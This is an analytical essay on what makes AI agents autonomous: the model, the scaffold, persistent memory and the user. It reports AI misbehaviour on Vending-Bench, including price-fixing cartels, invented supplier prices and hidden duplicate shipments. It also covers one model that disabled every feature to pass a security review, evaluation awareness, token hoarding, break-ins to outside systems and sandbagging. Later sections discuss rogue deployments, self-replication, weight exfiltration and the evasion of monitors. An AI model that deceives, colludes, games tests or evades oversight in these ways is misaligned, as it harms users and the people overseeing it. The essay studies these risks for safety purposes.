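The model also affects how an agent makes money. In the arena version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price-fixing. Later, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and never took part. Those two probably faced different rivals, which makes the second comparison less reliable.

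Opus 5.5 wasn't honest, though. It once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's input or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so Opus 5.5 hadn't simply misremembered. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol also lied, but GPT-6 Astra never did. Honesty didn't always reduce earnings in this test. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less, but Astra earned the most of all.

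A rougher comparison is with Auto-GPT, whose loop got little done with GPT-4 in 2023. ReAct, the simplest scaffold in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), is also a basic agent loop. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 in this loop succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, a figure that Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites. ReAct isn't Auto-GPT's code, and agents now have better tools, so the model doesn't account for all of the improvement. But the improvement evidently didn't require a more elaborate loop.

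Which model does best also depends on the work, so a model's useful autonomy evidently varies from job to job. Willison describes a game project whose developers found that Claude Fable 5, and then 5.1, could work as autonomously as they wanted. When they had GPT-6 Astra apply fixes from a security review, it secured the product by turning off every feature. On Vending-Bench, though, Fable 5.1 earned $5,422, about a third of Astra's total.

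Training can even give a model knowledge that makes a test unreliable. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench. It recalled the paper that describes the benchmark, treated a supplier's closure as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question, and suspected its trading partners were fake. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its score is a poor guide to how it would run a business it believed was real.

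Real businesses are harder to run. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents come up with their own businesses and run them for real money. One of them, Same Day Funeral Programs, has made two sales and lost $503.

### The same model in different scaffolds

METR ran the opposite test, comparing Opus 4.5 in ReAct with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe, a scaffold METR built, with GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In Triframe, one instance of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and further instances rate the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated one. Claude Code and Codex have much longer instructions, including advice to keep to-do lists, and each company has tuned its scaffold for its own models.

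The commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, did no better than ReAct and Triframe. When METR resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result.

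A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum critique of METR's measurements, disagrees, describing a general consensus that GPT models do better in Codex than elsewhere. METR concedes that it used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might suit the Codex scaffold much better, but doubts that switching would more than double the length of task the agent can finish. The commercial products are also designed for a user who checks in now and then. METR's tasks have no user, yet GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted.

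These results only partly support the first answer, because all four scaffolds METR compared contain an agent loop with tools. Without a loop, both models would have stopped after a single reply. They needed at least a simple loop, but a more elaborate one added little. METR's preliminary figures also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. If that holds up, the best scaffold depends on the model, as the fourth answer implies.

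Scaffolds may affect how an agent behaves more than what it can do. GPT-5.4 exposed passwords more often on SecLaw than on OpenClaw, and OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that its product scaffold and instructions prevent nearly all break-ins to outside systems. METR's comparison would not have detected either effect, because it measured which tasks the agents could finish.

A scaffold can also supply knowledge that the model couldn't have learned in training. In Moltbook's first days, agents wrote fairly accurately about the forum and their own memory files. Lewis checked the release notes of the major models and found that none had received new weights in that period, so the agents' knowledge of Moltbook must have come from text that the scaffold put into their inputs. One early post came from an agent that had spent the day updating its memory file. The models still had to be good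 enough to make sense of the text they were given. A character that Lewis set up on a chatbot app in 2024 could recite the history of philosophy but couldn't describe its own limits.

Inspecting an agent's scaffold can reveal only part of its autonomy. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the orchestration code around a model, which avoids the cost and danger of running the agent on a task. Such a score could show whether a program asks for approval before it acts. But Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7 run on the same code in Vending-Bench, so they should get the same score, even though one of them lost its money and the other multiplied it by 21.

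### Why the shares may have no single answer

Suppose the owner of the mailbox assistant tries a weak model and a strong one, each first in a chat window and then with an agent loop and a scheduler. For each setup, the owner counts how many of 100 new invoices the assistant handles correctly overnight.

| | Chat window | Loop and scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0 | 0 |
| Strong model | 0 | 90 |

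In this simplified example, nothing happens overnight in a chat window, and the weak model makes too many mistakes to finish a single invoice. If the owner starts with the weak model in a chat window and improves the model first, nothing changes until they add the scaffold and 90 invoices get finished, so the whole gain seems to come from the scaffold. If they add the scaffold first, the whole gain seems to come from the better model. Removing either part loses all 90 invoices, so by that measure each part is responsible for 100% of the result, and the shares add up to 200%.

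Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with an interaction term:

$$I = y_{11} - y_{10} - y_{01} + y_{00}$$

Here $y_{11}$ is the result with both improvements, $y_{10}$ and $y_{01}$ are the results with only one, and $y_{00}$ is the result with neither. If $I$ is zero, each improvement adds the same amount in either order, so the shares are clear. In the example, $I$ is 90, the entire result. Economists sometimes average each improvement's contribution over the two orders, a method called the Shapley value, which would give each improvement 45 invoices. This even split comes from the averaging rule and gives no further information about the model or the scaffold.

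In a real but less extreme case, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, an extra line at the start of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The table gives the share of runs in which the model took a forbidden shortcut.

| | Without the line | With the line |
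|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Cheating falls by 50 percentage points from the top left to the bottom right. If the model changes first, the new model accounts for 23 of those points and the extra line for 27. If the line is added first, it accounts for only 4 points and the model for 46. The line's share depends on the model because the line had little effect on the older model and a large one on the newer model. The exact figures may not hold up, since peralice spent only a couple of days on this and tested a single task, picked because it seemed likely to show an effect. But the split would depend on the order of the changes for any numbers with a large interaction.

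The answer also depends on what varies between the agents being compared. Vending-Bench gives every model the same scaffold, so differences in its results come from the models or from chance. In a company where every employee uses the same model, differences between agents would come from their scaffolds and their users.

Questions about a particular change are easier to answer. If MJ Rathbun's scaffold had required approval for each blog post, the operator would have had a chance to stop the attack on Shambaugh, regardless of how much of the agent's autonomy came from the model, the scaffold or the operator.

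### How much freedom do people allow?

Anthropic's study provides evidence on whether the autonomy lies in the person who set up the system. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from other companies' agents that run on Claude. In Claude Code, it measured turns, which last from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest have grown. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people went back to more ordinary work after the holidays.

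Anthropic points out that the rise was smooth, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. It concludes that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements probably played a part. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a series of small jumps could also look smooth. People don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out, and the published curve is a seven-day average.

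Users' approval habits are more direct evidence. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions do this in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions do it in over 40%. An agent that no longer has to ask has more operational autonomy, even if the software is the same.

Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. But some of this difference may come from which users stay. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

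The model also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic trains Claude to ask such questions, so this restraint comes from the model, and a different model in the same product might not have it.

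For other companies' agents, the researchers could examine only separate tool calls. In a sample of nearly a million, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, which is still about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Routine system checks on a heartbeat, which are much like a nightly disk backup, scored 8.0 for autonomy but only 1.1 for risk.

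Anthropic supports the fourth answer. It concludes that the autonomy of agents in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and that tests before release can't fully determine it. The substitution tests support this too. A loop is essential, the model matters a great deal once the loop works, and owners can raise or lower an agent's autonomy with a setting. Anthropic also found that people allow agents less freedom than the models could handle. If so, the model isn't always what limits autonomy, and autonomy could increase quickly without a new model.

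### Where does the agent end?

The fourth answer leaves open what counts as the whole system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone who measures a system's agency must first choose a frame of reference. They start from four conditions, largely taken from a 2009 definition co-written by the enactive cognitive scientist Di Paolo: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to its inputs to reach that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice by the observer.

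An observer can draw the boundary of the mailbox assistant around the model alone, around the model with its scaffold and files, or around all of these and the owner. Abel and colleagues borrow a similar example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person's stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.

The source of an action depends on how far back an observer traces its causes. When the assistant emails the printing firm on Thursday, it looks like the source of the email if the observer goes back only to the alarm, but like the owner's instrument if the observer goes back to the owner turning the system on.

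Goals are harder to identify, because an observer can attribute one to almost anything. The observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees wants 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude such cases, the observer needs a further rule, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether describing a system as having goals helps us understand it.

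Whether the assistant adapts depends on whether its memory files count as part of the system. The model alone can be treated as a fixed function, since the same input always produces the same probabilities. With the memory files included, the system adapts, because a note written on Monday changes what the assistant does on Thursday.

People who disagree about whether a language model can start anything may therefore just be drawing the agent's boundary in different places. Lewis notes that an OpenClaw agent's personality file may be on its owner's computer while the model runs in a rented data centre. A single task can also run across several data centres, so the agent has no single body.

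Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is too strong for questions of risk. If the frame contains only the model, we can't anticipate Thursday's email, because nothing happens in that frame until an input arrives. We can if the frame also includes the scheduler and the files. An investigator who wants to know whether changing a password would stop the agent needs to include the accounts as well. The choice of frame depends on the purpose, but some frames serve that purpose better than others. Abel and colleagues allow for this when they discuss choosing frames by how well they help us predict and explain, though they leave a precise definition of a frame to future work.

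The idea that autonomy depends on where an observer draws the boundary is more convincing for software agents of this kind than for animals. The enactive school would object that a living cell makes its own boundary, so an observer doesn't have to choose one. That may be right about cells, but a software agent has no membrane, and its owner can move its files to another machine.

### Goals in files and habits in weights

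If much of an agent's direction comes from text in its scaffold, people can read that text. *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2023) argues that, for this reason, language agents are safer than the alternatives. In the paper, a language agent is a scaffold that stores an agent's beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences and calls a language model to reason about them.

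They compare this with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Researchers once wanted such a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. Other systems, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys after they had more than enough. With a language agent, a person can write "put the red bricks on the blue ones", and the model has enough common sense to understand. The person can also read the agent's plan before it acts.

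Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate how much language agents could reduce the risk of catastrophe. They start from an estimate of about 10% for the chance that humanity loses control of human-level AI with catastrophic results, then lower the probability of each step towards that outcome and multiply the probabilities together. The result is 1.9% or 0.05%, depending on how much language agents are assumed to reduce each step. Several improvements multiply in this calculation, but the size of each reduction is a judgement.

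The argument depends on the model having no hidden agenda, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons to expect this. First, the model has no information indicating that its answers steer an agent, so it has no reason to slant them. Second, its weights don't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term plot in the agent's memory, where people could find it.

The first reason no longer holds for many agents. For example, the Vending-Bench instructions begin by describing the model as an "autonomous AI agent". The second reason is better, but it applies to plans, not dispositions. A tendency acquired in training persists between runs without a note, because the same weights produce it at every call. This may be why OpenAI's instances started a new message board so soon after the old one disappeared.

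Some of these habits are harmless. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway instead of going back. Others, such as behaving differently in tests, matter more for safety. Anthropic uses tools that look inside the model for signs that it thinks it is in a test. The tools connected such signs with something the model did in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company hardly estimates how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The awareness had an effect even though nobody had written "behave differently in tests" in a file. MJ Rathbun's personality file didn't contain an instruction to attack anyone either.

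The case for readable goals still has some merit. Grok 4.7 wrote a standing policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its Vending-Bench notes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected people to catch bad plans like this by reading an agent's memory. They also suggested having an older, more trusted model grade each plan and block the dangerous ones. A reader of their forum post doubted that they had given enough thought to attacks on the underlying model, since earlier proposals for protecting it had significant drawbacks.

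Being able to read an AI system's goals doesn't stop its owner from writing a bad one. Kirk-Giannini accepts this in a later reply to Yum, who argued that obedient AI systems are also more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini answers that the original claim was only about losing control of AI, not about misuse.

An agent can also deceive people without writing a policy in its notes. Opus 5.5 worked out its false price history in its reasoning and emailed it the same day, so an owner who read only the agent's goals and memory could easily have missed it.

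## Which catastrophic risks depend on persistence?

Persistence matters most for harms that require the model itself to carry out many steps over days or months. A chatbot could help a terrorist build a biological weapon in a single conversation by providing usable instructions, because the terrorist supplies the memory, the money and the months of work. An agent that copied itself to a rented server and kept running there would have to supply all of these itself.

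### One answer, a few acts or a long campaign

The main safeguard against dangerous instructions works on one reply at a time. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those 133 million chats ran without the filters between May 2025 and April 2026. Each chat could have produced a harmful answer, whether or not the model remembered the others.

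A scaffold can still affect this kind of risk. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were easier to misuse when they operated a computer through its graphical interface. In some tests they knowingly gave small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons.

Other threats need only a few acts because their effects last after the agent stops. A model could hide a backdoor in a company's code for a later model to use, even if the instance that wrote it never ran again. Sandbagging safety research, which means deliberately doing it poorly, would by contrast have to happen very often to matter, though each act would be simple. Instances could do this without sharing notes. In February, Anthropic thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to make a specific experiment take more than four times as long.

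| Threat | What the model has to do | What has to last |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | Give one harmful answer | The person's own project |
| A backdoor in a company's code | Take a few well-hidden actions | The flaw, until something uses it |
| Sandbagging on safety research | Do many tasks slightly badly | A tendency in the weights |
| A long hacking campaign | Find and use access for days or weeks | Access to the target and notes about it |
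| Slow accumulation of money or access | Gain a little in each of many runs | Accounts, passwords and records |
| A rogue deployment | Keep instances running without permission | Computing power, credentials, memory and a way to restart |

A persistent scaffold matters most for the last three. People can supply some of the continuity. In the 2025 hacking campaign, for example, the attackers set the goals and could have restarted any work that stopped.

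An agent can accumulate access without planning to. When Anthropic's staff tried out Opus 4.6, they saw "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens", which let a program into an account. The agent can't use such a token again if the scaffold deletes everything after a session, but if the scaffold saves the agent's files, the next run starts with access that nobody meant to give it.

### What a rogue deployment needs

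In a rogue deployment, instances run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. Anthropic's February report treats two versions separately. In the first, a model launches a lasting copy of itself on the company's systems with weaker safeguards. The copy could have its own chips or use a privileged connection to the model. In the second, the model copies its weights to an outside server and then buys or steals computing power.

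The second version has an extra obstacle, because a large model's weights are a very big file. Suppose they take up a terabyte and the company limits outgoing traffic from that system to one megabyte per second. The transfer would take about eleven and a half days, and staff could notice the unusual traffic at any point.

A smaller version needs neither special chips nor a copy of the weights. An agent could run on a cheap server and call its usual model through an account whose owner has stopped paying attention. Most of what it needs is standard equipment in a persistent scaffold:

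| Requirement | Does an ordinary scaffold supply it? | How people can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| A model to call | Only with a working account or a copy of the weights | The provider closes the account |
| Computing power | No, the owner provides or rents a machine | The owner switches it off or stops paying |
| Credentials | It stores those that the owner or the agent adds | Someone revokes them |
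| Memory | Yes | Someone deletes the files |
| A way to restart | Yes, through the scheduler | Someone removes the scheduled jobs |
| Freedom from oversight | No, but many owners rarely look | Someone reads the logs |

OpenClaw comes with memory and a scheduler, and its owners usually add credentials. These don't make the agent independent, because people still control the machine and the account and pay the bill. That control is a strong safeguard if they know the agent is running. If an owner forgets about an agent that has a payment card on file, the result is close to an accidental rogue deployment.

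### Small rogue deployments, but not robust ones

METR studied this threat in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how staff used the models. METR asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether an attempt could succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

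METR tested agents on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Where progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a rogue deployment would need.

For the second question, METR relied mostly on what agents had actually done and gave little weight to staged demonstrations. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* now lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived someone. The list can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, because METR chose the cases for showing it.

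A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. An AI agent is more exposed than the researcher was, because the best models still have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and monitors can read it.

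METR concluded that agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both limits assume that the company is investigating or trying to shut the deployment down, so we can't infer from them how long a small deployment would last if nobody suspected anything.

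An agent's motive for starting an unauthorised copy of itself could be to get more time or computing power for its task, rather than to take power. METR found that agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish, or to appear to have finished. It wasn't aware of agents doing anything egregious to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

### After the July incident

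METR also predicted that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. The attack on Hugging Face in July was a partial test of that prediction. Many of the instances worked together without permission for days, but they weren't a rogue deployment in the strict sense because OpenAI had started all of them.

The incident fits METR's earlier conclusion quite well. Once OpenAI treated the activity as a serious security problem, its staff could stop the runs. Until then, the instances didn't need to survive a determined attempt to shut them down, because nobody made one.

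METR has changed its view of agents' capabilities more than its view of their goals. The July instances together achieved things that METR thinks none could have achieved alone, so a deployment of many weak agents is more worrying than it looked in March. However, the instances still seemed to be trying to get a passing score.

METR has since published assessments of narrower questions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. A review of this kind can find gaps in an argument but can't establish whether the underlying evidence is right.

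METR had much more access for its November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold matters here because faster research would make the limits METR found in March outdated sooner, though it doesn't measure whether an agent could survive on its own.

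### Could a model copy itself and keep going?

In 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which agents get hold of their own weights, earn or steal money, buy computing power and run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale if agents became capable enough.

Replication changes what it takes to last. A single agent has to avoid every fatal mistake, but a population can survive if the copies replace each other fast enough. Let $R$ be the number of new copies that each copy sets up, on average, before it stops for good. If $R$ is below 1, the population dies out, and the expected number of copies that ever run, counting the first, is

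$$\frac{1}{1-R}$$

Let $R$ be the average number of new copies that each copy makes. At $R = 0.8$, the expected total is five copies, including the first. At $R = 1.2$, the expected number of copies grows by a fifth each generation, and the tenth generation after the first is about six times as large as the first. A modest increase in how long copies last or how much they earn can therefore turn a population that would die out into one that is expected to keep growing. The calculation ignores weaknesses that copies may share. If they all pay with the same stolen card, for example, the bank can stop them all at once by cancelling it.

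In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench benchmark tested the separate skills involved in self-replication: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a protected system, setting up copies on new machines and persisting there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task, and on nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions. Models could rent servers and get weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and build lasting deployments.

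Ten attempts make a large difference to such a score. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only about 7% of the time has an even chance of at least one success in ten:

$$1-(1-0.067)^{10} \approx 0.50$$

Failing to rent a server has few consequences, so an agent might get ten tries at it, but it probably wouldn't get that many at stealing model weights from a company that was watching.

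RepliBench's scores are now old, and they measure separate skills rather than a whole operation. By February 2026, Anthropic judged that running a self-sufficient operation while avoiding detection was "likely near or beyond the limits" of Opus 4.6. It based this judgement on the model's general abilities, not on a full replication test. Even if the judgement was right, later models might need only a little more ability to run such an operation.

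### Do low risk ratings assume that models forget?

Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models has risen during 2026. In February the rating was "very low but not negligible". In April, in an update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The Next Web reports that the company raised the rating to low in August.

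A good part of the February report's argument is that a harmful plan would be hard to carry from one session to another, although the report does mention sessions with memory, compaction and sub-agents. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a model that turned harmful partway through a task could cause a catastrophe "within a single context window". To continue beyond that window, the model would have to pass its aims to other sessions through "plain-text channels that are monitored".

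The argument therefore depends on somebody, or some program, reading what the agents write. At the time, automatic monitors checked at least 10% of the prompts from most of Anthropic's staff who used Claude Code. Suppose a monitor reads 10% of all inputs and recognises a harmful plan half the time. If the plan appears in $k$ inputs, the chance of catching it at least once is

$$1-(1-0.1 \times 0.5)^k$$

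This gives about a 23% chance of detection for five inputs and 90% for 45. Longer plans are easier to catch, so persistence can help defenders too. But the formula assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch the plan at every input. A rogue deployment that bypasses the monitor gives it no inputs to check, and Anthropic rated monitoring as only a weak safeguard against a lasting rogue deployment inside the company. For outside customers, it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond ordinary ways for people to report a problem.

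Anthropic also expected that if harmful information spread to hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it. The message board at OpenAI suggests that readable text can go for days without anyone reading it. This doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, which was about deployments with safeguards like its own.

The lack of a consistent goal was another reason for the low rating. Anthropic's tests found "no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in Opus 4.6. Anthropic accepted that the model might still behave badly in rare situations the tests had missed, which it calls context-dependent misalignment. Such a situation normally ends with the session, but a scaffold can make it recur if the agent saves the text that set off the behaviour and loads it every morning. The bad goals in the experiment by Das and colleagues passed from one agent to the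 next in much the same way.

Another reason for doubting that models could replicate has weakened since February, when Anthropic wrote that replication "would require more longer-term agency in software settings than we observed". None of the 16 employees it surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools, and they named week-long tasks as one of the gaps. By November, the best agents could finish some tasks that take a person about a working week.

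Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) puts more weight on secrecy. Its first claim is that "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. A forum summary, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, calls this the most important claim in the argument, because Anthropic often treats a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that the danger doesn't exist. This inference works only if a dangerous model would have left evidence.

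The summary also sets out why Anthropic expects to stop most harm from its own use of the models. A harmful model would probably try more than once, some attempts would happen where monitors could see them, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then act. If each of these four steps had a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain would work about 66% of the time:

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

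Anthropic doesn't give these figures, and its real chances may be much better. In June at OpenAI, the failure came at the last step, after a security tool had raised an alert.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice. During one of its evaluations, models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only because the events at OpenAI prompted a review. thezvi still thinks current models probably lack strong covert abilities, but expects this to become less true over time.

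thezvi has another objection, which applies directly to persistent scaffolds. Anthropic's threat model leaves out sloppy work and honest mistakes, while much of the damage at OpenAI seemed incidental to what the instances were trying to do. An agent that follows an outdated note every day for a month needs no hidden goal and no covert ability. The August report's argument about secrecy gives little reassurance about that agent, though most of the harm it could do would fall well short of a catastrophe.

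### Money, mistakes and records

There are good reasons to expect a long unauthorised operation to fail. It has to cover its own costs, and agents have so far been poor at running real businesses, such as the one that sold funeral programmes. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that an escaped model would end up "shut down for lack of funds or due to technical errors", even if nobody tried to stop it.

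It would also have to stay hidden through many separate acts. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a side task while appearing to work only on its main one. With a monitor reading its reasoning, it succeeded 18% of the time. If a plan needed five such acts and each had the same independent chance, it would succeed about once in 5,000 attempts:

$$0.18^5 \approx 0.0002$$

The test was rough because it had no human results for comparison and no special training to get the model's best performance. Still, the calculation shows why a long secret plan is much harder than a single secret act. A few clear detections are also enough for the company to withdraw the model or watch it more closely, so failed attempts make later ones harder.

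Anthropic suggested that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. thezvi rejects this for Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and sees no reason to presume that its escape "would not be quite bad". Anthropic's February argument was about a weaker model, so it doesn't settle the question for Model 2.

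The lack of evidence for long-term power-seeking matters more. Four companies opened their internal systems to METR, and it learned of no clear case outside artificial scenarios. Anthropic thought the misbehaviour it had seen in Opus 4.6 was "well explained by the simple goal of completing assigned tasks". A model with that goal has little reason to spend a year hiding on a server and saving money.

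These objections are strongest against an agent that has to support and conceal itself. An ordinary persistent agent has an owner who pays for its computing power and permits it to run. Its records may be complete, but they can't stop anything until somebody reads them. The July instances didn't have to earn money either, because OpenAI was paying for their computing power while they attacked another company.

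## How can persistent systems be tested and limited, and who answers for them?

An ordinary persistent agent runs with its owner's permission and money, so safeguards have to come from the people who test and limit it, and from rules that hold someone responsible for any damage it causes.

### What a single session can't show

Most agents start each task afresh. Ding and colleagues point out that such an agent can be judged to be behaving well if its current prompt is clean and it has authority for its tool calls. This argument fails when the agent uses records saved from earlier tasks. Suppose the owner asks the mailbox assistant to pay the printing firm. The request is harmless and the owner has authorised the payment tool, but the assistant takes the account number from a note it saved in March, and the firm has since changed banks. A test in a fresh session would have missed this fault,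 because an assistant with an empty memory would have had to look up the current number.

Kasneci and Kasneci want testers to judge whole sequences of interactions, including attacks in which someone spreads a harmful request over many innocent-looking messages. They present no new data, but the Enron experiments on memory support them. A test of the mailbox assistant could follow the same logic:

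1. Install the scaffold that the owner will actually use, with the same tools, schedule and approval settings.
2. Feed the assistant three months of realistic mail and save a copy of its memory after each month.
3. Give it the same tasks with an empty memory and with each saved copy, several times each.
4. Give the model the same tasks without any memory system, to find out which failures the memory causes.

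Testers should also let some copies run for weeks without a reset, because tests that start from a saved memory can't show what happens when the agent keeps acting on its own bad notes.

Rare failures require a lot of runs. If each run has an independent probability $p$ of harm, the chance of seeing none in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean runs that testers need before they can be 95% confident that the risk is below $p$:

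$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per run, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. One assistant that wakes every half hour would take 625 days to complete them. A hundred copies would take just over six days, but each would have built up less than a week of memory. Testers could start every copy with the same memory, built up over three months, but the copies would then share any mistake in it. To avoid that, testers would need memories from many different owners.

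An assistant can also give correct answers while its stored records are wrong. Ding and colleagues propose a test protocol, AOEP, that scores changes to what the assistant has stored as well as the quality of its answers. Suppose an owner withdraws permission to order stationery. An ordinary test might ask the assistant whether it may still place orders and accept a "no". Testers using a protocol like this would also check whether the permission remains in a summary or a scheduled job. The AOEP pilot suggests that this is hard to do because current memory software doesn't expose some of the information testers need.

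### How far do current tests go?

Evaluators already use parts of this design. Vending-Bench runs one agent with notes and reminders for a simulated year, but scores it mainly on its bank balance. METR's time horizon comes from separate tasks, so it can't measure how an agent changes as its memory fills up. Anthropic considered sessions with memory and compaction in its February risk report, and has since concluded that pre-release tests can't fully determine how autonomous an agent will be in use.

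Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, as OpenAI did before the July attack, but such tests reveal little about the finished product and can themselves do harm. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several other tests that summer in which models reached systems outside the test environment. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used an unintended internet connection to search for answers on GitHub. One of three break-ins by Claude models went unnoticed for months. A model without its usual safeguards evidently needs stronger containment than a finished product does.

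Investigations after an incident can fill some of the gaps. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the models in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. They might also retrain the models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its own inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of this standard, since it lasted six days and the researchers couldn't rerun the main model. For a persistent agent, investigators would also need its memory and schedule as they were at the time of the incident.

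### Limits for each part of the scaffold

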